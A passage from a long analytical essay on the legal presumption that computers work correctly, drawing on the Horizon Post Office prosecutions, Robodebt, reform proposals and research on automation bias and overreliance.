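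The comparison with traffic lights was weak because people at a junction can see that a light has stuck on red, whereas a wrong total on a screen looks just like a right one. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a later example from the courts' own software, a bug at HM Courts & Tribunals Service that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently missing.

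The Law Commission considered how a defendant who knew nothing about a machine could show that it was faulty. It concluded that courts could not demand more evidence than someone in the defendant's position could be expected to produce, so very little evidence would sometimes be enough. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Post Office had supported the repeal, according to Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*.

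### What a defendant has to produce

Under the present rule, when the prosecution produces a computer record at trial, the court presumes that the computer was working correctly. If the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must then prove that it was. In principle, "may not" is a low threshold for the defendant to meet. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

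The presumption is difficult to rebut because evidence of a fault usually belongs to someone other than the person disputing the computer's output. The table lists evidence that could have helped a defendant in the Post Office cases, which involved Horizon, a computer system built and run by the technology company Fujitsu.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and cash counts | Whether the branch's own papers agreed with the screen | The branch, until auditors arrived |
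| Detailed transaction logs | When a discrepancy appeared and what preceded it | Fujitsu, which supplied them to the Post Office on request |
| Known error log | Whether engineers had seen the same symptoms before | Fujitsu |
| Records of remote changes | Whether somebody outside the branch had altered its accounts | Fujitsu |
| Complaints from other branches | Whether the problem was widespread | The Post Office |

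A defendant without these records can say only that the figures are wrong, and a guilty defendant could say the same. According to Computer Weekly, the barrister Paul Marshall has noted that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left welfare recipients to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

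A computer system's overall reliability can be a poor guide to why a particular sum is missing. Suppose that 10,000 branches each balance their accounts ten times, and that 100 of the resulting 100,000 sets of accounts show an unexplained shortfall. Honest mistakes by staff cause 70 of the shortfalls, theft causes 20 and software faults cause ten. The prosecutor brings only the shortfalls to court, so 20 of the 100 cases are thefts. The software was right in 99.99% of all the accounts, so the presumption seems well founded, but a jury that reasons from that figure will greatly overestimate the chance that the defendant is a thief.

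A system can also be good enough for its owner's purposes but not for a court's. A company with a turnover of billions may accept an occasional error of £20,000 in its accounts, but someone can be sent to prison if that error falls on one branch.

### Shortfalls in the branches

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Most branches belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often run a shop on the same premises. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated them as liable for almost any shortfall Horizon showed.

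The software made it hard to dispute a figure. To open a new accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to pay in the missing money or accept it as a debt. Some used their savings or borrowed from relatives. Others declared cash that was not there so they could open the next morning, which looked like false accounting.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge in return for her guilty plea to false accounting, and people in her village helped her repay the money. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether Horizon's figures were right.

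English law allows private prosecutions, and the Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers, so it could prosecute her itself. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it also controlled access to the computer records.

Totals for the Horizon prosecutions differ because they cover different prosecutors and years. BBC News used to report that the Post Office had prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2014. Its later reports give more than 900 prosecutions, about 700 by the Post Office between 1999 and 2015 and another 283 by other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) also gives over 900 but does not break them down by prosecutor.

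### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, contested the computer evidence. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £75,000, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for records that might reveal faults in Horizon. A Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence for the prosecution. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

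Shortly before Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 40 branches. It could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when the central system recorded a loss or a gain. The staff noted that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, and that branches might use it to blame the system. The Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report on the bug days before the trial began, but Misra's defence never received it.

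In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that the same engineer had breached an expert witness's duty by not telling courts about bugs he knew of. People who had been convicted needed that advice for their appeals but did not receive it until 2020. Fujitsu could also alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.

### The Bates judgment and the quashed convictions

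Sub-postmasters got a full examination of Horizon by suing the Post Office as a group. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, led 555 claimants in *Bates v Post Office*. Experts from both sides studied Fujitsu's records and gave evidence. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat. Days before the ruling, the parties had settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

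Few defendants could have matched that effort. In a civil case, the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. He lost in 2007, and an order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. Individual appeals were slow, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed all remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met conditions on the type of offence, its date and whether the branch used Horizon. The Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. Nobody had to prove that a bug had caused a particular shortfall. The government accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people. Scotland passed its own Act.

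A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covers compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters and their families, and reports that 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Sir Wyn concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. He left detailed questions of blame to a later part of the report. The government has published a dashboard of the Inquiry's recommendations since March 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) shows that the dashboard was last updated in October.

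### How far the presumption was to blame

Hamilton blames the rule, and told Computer Weekly that the prosecution "should have to prove" the computer was working. The government puts more weight on how the Post Office behaved. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and points out that a new presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

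Much of the history supports the ministry. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. If the Post Office had given Misra's lawyers the report on the bug, they could have argued that Horizon may not have been working and so moved the burden back to the prosecution. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 decision on failures of investigation and disclosure. It also found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss that the accused had to disprove, but it attributed this to the Post Office's conduct and not to the rule of evidence.

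The presumption makes it easier for the prosecution to disclose too little. If the prosecution does not have to prove that a computer works, the computer's fault records may seem irrelevant until the defence alleges a particular fault, but the defence may need those records to know what to allege. The presumption can also affect defendants who plead guilty, as Hamilton did, because a solicitor who expects the court to accept the computer's figures has more reason to advise that plea. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

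The Post Office's conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation either, because other prosecutors, who neither owned Horizon nor were the alleged victim, brought 283 of the cases. They still depended on the Post Office for information about the system, and the presumption gave them little reason to ask for more.

Cases from before Horizon suggest that restoring section 69 would not be enough. In the 1990s some branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran on an ordinary personal computer. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two Capture convictions from that decade to the Court of Appeal. Section 69 was still in force at the time of both. If the court finds that faulty software led to them, section 69 failed to prevent the kind of injustice that people now want it to prevent.

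The Post Office is opposing these appeals. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, quotes a May 2026 letter from the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, saying that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that other evidence might support the convictions. The government's Horizon Compensation Advisory Board called his arguments neither balanced nor persuasive, and said the Post Office had a blatant conflict of interest. Until the court rules, the Capture cases are only suggestive. But *Shephard* supports the same conclusion, because a Post Office manager who had seen no trouble with Horizon might have satisfied section 69 as easily as the store detective did.

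The presumption was therefore probably a contributing cause rather than the main one. Requiring the prosecution to disclose fault records would have addressed the problem in Misra's case more directly than requiring it to call a witness to say the computer was working.

### Options for reform

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to reinstate the old rule, section 69 (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A month later she proposed a more flexible version. According to Hansard, it would abolish the common-law presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have to give parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

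That version would admit most routine evidence without argument. Its weakness is that defendants would still need information to challenge evidence, so much would depend on what court rules required the prosecution to disclose.

In a 2020 paper for the Ministry of Justice, Marshall and several computer scientists and lawyers proposed disclosure in two stages. In the first, a party relying on computer evidence would hand over documents that a well-run organisation should already have, such as logs of known errors, records of software changes and security audits. If these revealed a possible problem, or the party could not produce them, it would have to prove in the second stage that no such problem had affected the evidence.

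The first stage would give defendants the information they need to raise a doubt, without having to guess which fault to look for. A dishonest prosecutor could still leave a bug out of the log, but a duty to produce a named document is easier to enforce than a general duty to disclose anything helpful. A judge can ask where the log is, and an engineer who signs a false copy has told a specific lie.

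Prosecutors' main objection is that proving software reliable would slow ordinary cases. Hansard's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records that the previous government, replying to an earlier amendment in 2024, said "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", so any change could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron answered that if computer evidence is so common, it should not be "above the law". *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’*, an article by the law firm EMM Legal, says amending the rule could be one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

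The objection about cost is strongest against a rule that requires full proof in every case. If 100,000 prosecutions a year relied on software and a full expert examination cost £20,000, examining every case would cost £2 billion a year. Handing over the standard documents, at £50 a case, would cost £5 million.

| Rule | Cases with a full examination | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full examination in every case | 100,000 | £2 billion |
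| Two stages, 2% of cases go to the second | 2,000 | £45 million |
| Two stages, 20% of cases go to the second | 20,000 | £405 million |

These figures are invented, but they show that the cost of a staged rule depends mostly on how many cases reach the second stage. That number may rise whatever Parliament does. In Hansard's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, a peer warns that any defence lawyer can already point to Horizon to show that the presumption is wrong. A judge would need some power to refuse challenges with no basis in the documents, without demanding proof that only the system's owner could give.

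### Complex software and AI

The ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The new rule would apply to accounting programs such as Horizon and to automated fraud detection, but not to text messages, emails, digital photographs, breathalyser readings or reports of what police extracted from a phone.

This would spare the police and courts a lot of work, but the distinction is hard to defend on technical grounds. A breathalyser uses software to turn a measurement into a number, and a phone extraction program can miss messages or give them the wrong time. The better argument for leaving breathalysers out is that they do a narrow task and officials can test a standard model against known samples. A large accounting system, by contrast, changes with each update and handles transactions that no tester thought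 of.

AI creates a different problem because it can work as designed and still be wrong. A face-recognition system with no bugs may still match the wrong man to a photograph in one search in 50. Section 69 and the presumption both concern whether the computer was operating properly, and this system would be. A court needs to know its error rate on similar photographs. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both rules were outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. Its examples include tools that identify suspects and generative AI that drafts witness statements.

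*A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (Thimbleby, 2025) argues for going beyond the courtroom and regulating digital technology and its developers. Regulation could catch faults before they lead to prosecutions, but it would take much longer than changing a rule of evidence.

### The American proposal

In the United States, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed a rule for machine-generated evidence. According to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee spent three years on the subject and identified two problems: machine outputs that function as expert testimony, and fake audio or video.

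Proposed Rule 707, in the draft reproduced by CABA, would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The court could admit the evidence only if it met the standard for expert testimony. According to the National Law Review, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments".

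Unlike the English presumption, the draft rule would make the party using the machine prove its reliability first. But it probably would not have helped Misra, because an accounting system's record of a balance is not obviously expert opinion, and the prosecution did call an expert at her trial. Public comment closed in February 2026. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the draft had met opposition but that the committee might still keep it, perhaps without the exemption for simple instruments. Some litigators supported a rule because they had seen judges accept AI evidence at face value.

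### What the British government has decided

In December 2024, Baroness Kidron tried to change the presumption through a data bill. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for sub-postmasters, pointed out that the minister responding for the government had signed a similar amendment that April, when her party was in opposition.

The Ministry of Justice ran its call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut and what should replace it. Stephen Mason, a lawyer who has long campaigned against the rule, called the exercise overdue but most welcome. In the Lords, a speaker in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* called the exercise "a backward step", because the government was asking questions that campaigners thought they had already answered.

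In March 2026 Lord Keen, for the opposition, asked the minister, Baroness Levitt, what had come of the call for evidence, which was by then about a year old. Lord Arbuthnot said a meeting had left him with the impression that she was determined to deal with computer evidence through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, and not through an Act. She had also sent him a letter comparing other countries. By his account of it, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a strict statutory process. He argued that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt, though one-line summaries of the rules show little about how strictly judges apply them.

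Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew her amendment, saying that "the devil will be in the detail of the rules" and the guidance for prosecutors, so the presumption survived. The ministry does not appear to have published the summary of responses it promised "in due course", and it is unclear whether anybody has drafted the new rules. Criminal Procedure Rules would not help someone in Castleton's position, because they do not apply in civil courts. Lord Arbuthnot complained in Hansard that the plan "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable.

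The government has moved faster on disclosure. In July 2026 it accepted an independent review's recommendations, including a law to let police use AI to review evidence. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* explains that an average fraud case contains over four million documents and that officers now have to summarise by hand every file that might be relevant. An AI tool might find a bug report that a tired officer would miss, but it might also leave the report out of its summary, and a defendant who doesn't know the report exists cannot ask for it.

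## How trust hides the errors that would correct it

Each time a court convicted a sub-postmaster on Horizon's figures, the Post Office could cite the conviction as further evidence that Horizon worked. A milder version can happen in an honest office with no courts involved. People who trust a system check it less, so they find fewer of its errors. The system then looks more accurate, so managers move reviewers to other work or raise the daily quota, and the remaining staff find even fewer errors. This loop can run for years without any change in the system.

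### Reported errors and real ones

If people learn of errors only by checking, and choose which outputs to check at random, then

reported error rate = true error rate × share checked × detection rate.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a month and 3% of them are wrong. At first, staff check half of the outputs and catch 80% of the errors in the ones they check. Later they check a fifth, more hurriedly, and catch 50%.

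| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 300 | 300 |
| Outputs checked | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found | 120 | 30 |
| Reported error rate | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Errors that get through | 180 | 270 |
| Errors found per 100 checks | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Error reports fall by three quarters, and a manager might well credit the latest software update. But even if the update had doubled the true error rate to 6%, staff would find only 60 errors, half as many as at first.

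The manager can remove part of the illusion by dividing the errors found by the number of checks. The number of errors found per check falls by only 37.5%, because it depends on the detection rate but not on how many outputs staff check. To remove the rest, she would need to know the detection rate, which few offices measure.

The mistake then affects the decision to keep checking. If each missed error costs £500, as before, a check that catches half of errors saves an average of 0.03 × 0.50 × £500 = £7.50, well above its £2 cost. A manager who takes the reported 0.3% as the true error rate calculates a saving of only 75p and cuts the checks again.

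### The evidence for each step

Experiments give the best support for the first step, in which trust reduces checking. In Wickens's study, pilots looked at their gauges less than half as often when they had an alarm they knew to be perfect. Zerilli and colleagues conclude from decades of research that automation bias and lapses of attention seem to get worse as automation improves. But workload and boredom also reduce checking, so a fall in checks does not prove that trust has risen.

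The second step, from fewer checks to fewer errors found, is mostly arithmetic, but it depends on which checks people drop. Suppose 240 of the 300 errors are in 2,000 handwritten invoices. If the clerk checks only those invoices and catches 80% of their errors, she finds 192, which is more than she found by checking 5,000 invoices at random.

There is less evidence that a clean record raises a system's reputation across an organisation. The experiments on false reliability claims found that individual users revise their expectations when they see a machine fail or succeed. It is largely conjecture that managers and outside buyers respond the same way when fewer errors are reported.

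The evidence for the last step, in which managers relax the rules, comes from case histories, of which Patriot is the clearest. After the system's apparent success in 1991, the Army cut crews' training and later made automatic engagement the default. Human review also declined at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but there the code had grown faster than the number of reviewers, and there is no sign that managers cut review because they had seen few faults. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to follow one organisation for years and know its system's true error rate throughout.

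### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some errors stay hidden however carefully people check. If a system's output decides what happens to someone, nobody sees what would have happened after the opposite decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only some cases get a label of "right" or "wrong".

Suppose a bank's program approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 40 of them fail to repay. It refuses the other 200, of whom 150 would have repaid. The bank's records show 40 mistakes in 800 loans, an error rate of 5%. Counting the wrongful refusals as well, the program made 190 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, or 19%. Auditing the loans more thoroughly would not reveal the other 150, and a new version of the program trained on those loans would have no data on how refused applicants behave.

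*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, examines bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have come back to court. Because some judges release more people than others, the researchers could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges as some indication of how those detained by strict judges might have behaved. The method works only if the judges see similar defendants, and it can't be used to assess people whom even the most lenient judge would detain. A bank could get better evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, though it would lose money on some of the loans.

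Debt collection has a related problem because a payment from someone who never owed the debt looks the same in the creditor's accounts as a payment from someone who did.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

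The law based a person's benefit on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. Unless the recipient supplied better information, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the recipient had declared.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses her job, claims benefit and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $500 of income in each fortnight on benefit. If benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), she would be billed $200 for each of those 13 fortnights. The total would be $2,600, plus a possible 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing. Students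 were especially likely to have uneven earnings because, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, officers used the same tax data only to choose files for review, examining about 20,000 a year that were most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply details of the person's pay. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 and expected most cases to go through without an officer looking at them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records manager Scott Britton's evidence that he had resisted the launch because of unresolved faults and learned while on leave that it had gone ahead.

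The expected savings depended on removing that human work. The government announced that the package containing Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. For the first 866,857 cases, planners expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 a case. But a discrepancy in the data did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, so the planners were wrong to expect the remaining files to yield as much. A savings target gives managers little reason to look for false debts, since each one they cancel leaves them further from the target.

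Recipients now had to find the errors. Some had to account for earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to reply online. Some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and the system averaged earnings when people did not respond. Others confirmed online that the annual figure was right, with no warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

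In the formula's terms, the recipients had become the checkers. If 40% of people with false debts respond and half of those prove their case, 200 of every 1,000 false debts are corrected and the other 800 are treated as money owed.

### The warnings

Officials had several chances to discover that averaging was unlawful or unreliable.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
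| Mid-2016 | A tribunal set aside a debt in a case about whether the department needed fortnightly pay records | Staff received instructions to keep following the existing process |
| November 2016 | A recipient appealed to the tribunal's higher level over a debt of $2,495 | A departmental lawyer recommended waiving all of it, since a hearing would cost more and might bring up the debt process |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice | Officials gave an untrue explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied |
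| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | The Department of Social Services neither acted on the draft nor had it finalised |

Overtrust does not explain all of this, because some officials knew about the legal problem and concealed it. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the four other people it investigated.

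Many others seem to have relied on assurances they had not examined. In January 2017 a senior manager who knew little about averaging sent her superior an explanation, drafted by specialists, that the practice dated back to at least 1981. Officials kept using this argument to defend the scheme to ministers. It was misleading because officers had previously averaged income only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result was about right. Any reputation averaging had was therefore based on an easier task. Barry Jackson, who was running the department over the holidays, did ask what legal authority there was for averaging. An acting senior lawyer thought the arguments in a first draft of the answer were weak and suggested getting outside advice.

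Robodebt also followed the loop in a different order. The government removed the checks to save money, before the automated system had any record to justify removing them, and its good reputation came later. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system had technical faults but raised accurate debts on the information available. According to the Royal Commission, ministers and officials then cited his report against all critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman had relied on the departments for documents and explanations, and Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report. His approval therefore involved little independent checking, but it still improved the scheme's reputation.

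The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. The following year it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off $1.751 billion in debts. These figures cover every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who did owe something, so they do not measure how many debts were false, and nobody knows the true error rate.

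The scheme cost more than it saved. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quoted the Royal Commission's estimates of $971 million in total costs and $565 million in net costs, which imply savings of about $406 million. These figures exclude later compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that members of a class action received about $112 million in 2022 and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026. The lawyers administering the second settlement expect to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

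### What breaks the loop

The loop depends on errors that people find only by checking. Other errors are obvious without a check. If a payroll program pays nobody on Friday, for example, staff will complain the same day. Suppose that 20% of the 300 monthly errors in the earlier example are of this kind. The office then learns of 60 errors without checking. Thorough checks find 96 of the remaining 240, for a total of 156, while hurried checks find 24, for a total of 84. Reports still fall when checks become hurried, but by 46% instead of 75%. If the true error rate doubled, the hurried office would report 168 errors, more than it did when its checks were thorough, so managers would have some warning.

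A false debt is obvious to recipients who remember what they earned, but they also need a way to make the department listen. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. Some recipients still won at the first level of the tribunal, but the department corrected only their cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so later recipients could not cite them.

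An organisation can also protect a bad rule by settling with anyone likely to defeat it. The cases that go to judgment are then mostly those it expects to win, which is another form of selective labels. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as nil in the hope of ending the case. But its lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In a second case, Amato, the government settled and the court made a declaration to the same effect.

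Independent records help if they answer the question in dispute. The tax office's data came from employers, not the department, but annual totals could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Payslips and bank statements could. In January 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, asked whether recipients could enter the pay shown on their bank statements, since these were easier to find for earlier years.

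A recipient with an inexplicable debt may suspect her own memory, but she has more reason to suspect the system once she reads about hundreds of others with the same problem. Press coverage became intense in December 2016, and the department paused the online system in January while it made improvements. Yet averaging, the rule that produced the debts, lasted almost three more years, during which the government attacked critics in the media. Publicity led the government to repair the website and letters, but ending averaging took court cases in which the government had to defend the rule or concede.

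### From scandal to undertrust

A public failure can reverse the loop. Suppose the office in the earlier example suffers a scandal and starts checking all 10,000 outputs, with 80% detection. It now finds 240 errors a month instead of 30. Reported errors have risen eightfold although the system is no worse, and anyone who takes the reports at face value will think it has collapsed. Users who had expected near-perfection are likely to react most strongly, as they do after a first failure. Complaint figures need the same caution. Complaints about welfare debts and data-matching almost tripled in December 2016, when the department was sending out far more notices and newspapers were reporting other recipients' complaints.

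Blame changes too. The benefits officer in the earlier example overrode the program only if she was at least 92% sure it was wrong. If a scandal raises the blame for following a wrong output from 2 to 90, her threshold falls to (1 + 10) ÷ (10 + 90), or 11%. That is below 18%, the best threshold for everyone affected, so she now overrides some outputs she should follow.

Distrust can also spread to systems that do not share the fault. The childcare benefits scandal may have had this effect on the Dutch civil servants who were warier of an algorithm than of a human expert. Robodebt's central fault was a rule that estimated income by dividing annual earnings by 26, and a clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same false debts. Automation let the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officers who might have noticed the error. If a government responded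 by refusing ever to match tax and welfare data, it would also lose the older method, in which a mismatch only prompted an officer to open the file and ask the employer.

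## What training, accountability and interface changes achieve

A badly designed training course, like distrust after a scandal, can make people reject outputs they should follow. The user in the earlier example followed 60 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 20 of 900 right ones, so she made 920 correct decisions. If a course full of warnings leads her to follow only 30 wrong outputs but reject 80 right ones, her over-reliance halves, but her correct decisions fall to 890.

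The course is still worthwhile if following an incorrect output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, since the total harm falls from 620 units to 380. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the course has made her work worse. A trial therefore has to count both kinds of mistake to show whether such a course helps.

### Practising with failures

People who have only seen a machine succeed have little reason to check it, so some trainers make it fail on purpose. In 2008, the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and advised how to handle them. The researchers exposed some trainees to rare failures of the aid, and measured complacency by how much information each person checked to verify its advice.

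Trainees who experienced failures were significantly less complacent, though the training probably did not remove complacency. The evidence that it improved their decisions is weaker. Commission errors were associated with high complacency, but a person could check too little and still not make a commission error. The study was also too small to detect most changes in these errors. If each group had 12 people, even a fall from six people making the error to two would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.19).

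A companion experiment, also with 24 people, suggests that trainees learn mainly about the kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let one group experience an alarm that missed faults, and only told the other group that failures might occur. The first group became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer omission errors. But the experience did not affect their complacency about the aid's diagnoses or their number of commission errors. A clerk who practises on invoices that the program skipped may similarly learn to look for missing entries but still accept misread amounts.

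The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion seems too strong for omission errors, given the companion experiment, but it fits the results for commission errors. Instructions alone have worked poorly. Skitka's students, for example, followed most of their aid's wrong directives despite a warning that it could err.

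Failure training takes simulator time and can also produce undertrust. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure, and found that bad experiences had the stronger effects. A trainee who starts from a uniform prior and sees two failures in ten exercises will estimate an error rate of 3/12, or 25%. If the real system errs once in 1,000 cases, she may reject a lot of good advice. Trainers can limit this by telling trainees the true rate and explaining that the exercises contain far more failures than normal work.

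### Being answerable for accuracy

Some people rely on a machine because it seems to take responsibility off them, as some of Skitka's students apparently did. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether making people answerable for their results would help. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than those who had to answer for their tracking or for nothing.

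A student who expected to defend her tracking had good reason to watch the moving target and let the automated aid monitor the gauges. Accountability therefore made people more careful about whatever they had to answer for, which might not be where care was most needed.

The same problem can arise if an employer holds staff accountable for following a procedure. Suppose a nurse has to show that she consulted a dosing program and recorded its advice. If the program recommends a dangerous dose and she gives it, she has still met the requirement. If she instead has to explain why the dose was right for this patient, she needs to know the patient's weight and kidney function, and she could notice from them that the program is wrong. A procedure that requires her to look up those facts before she accepts the dose can have the same benefit. Accountability for accuracy also makes her answerable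 for overriding a correct dose, so it gives her no reason to reject advice just to look independent.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. In a 1998 flight simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots may already feel so responsible for the aircraft that an experimenter's instructions add little.

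In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case instilling the feeling in others might not help. The pilots' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since they tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) similarly reported benefits for people who perceived themselves as accountable.

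Accountability is easy to announce, but it does not give people the time or evidence they need to find errors. Its effect on under-reliance is also less clear, because omission and commission errors both involve relying on the machine too much. To measure under-reliance, a study would have to count separately how often people reject correct advice.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts the habit of accepting an output without much thought, for example by making users give their own answer first.

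*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features in an online task about meals. Participants looked at a photograph, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. A further group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two of nine conditions. The reported results exclude three exploratory conditions.

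When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the rates were 30% and 26%, and the difference was not significant.

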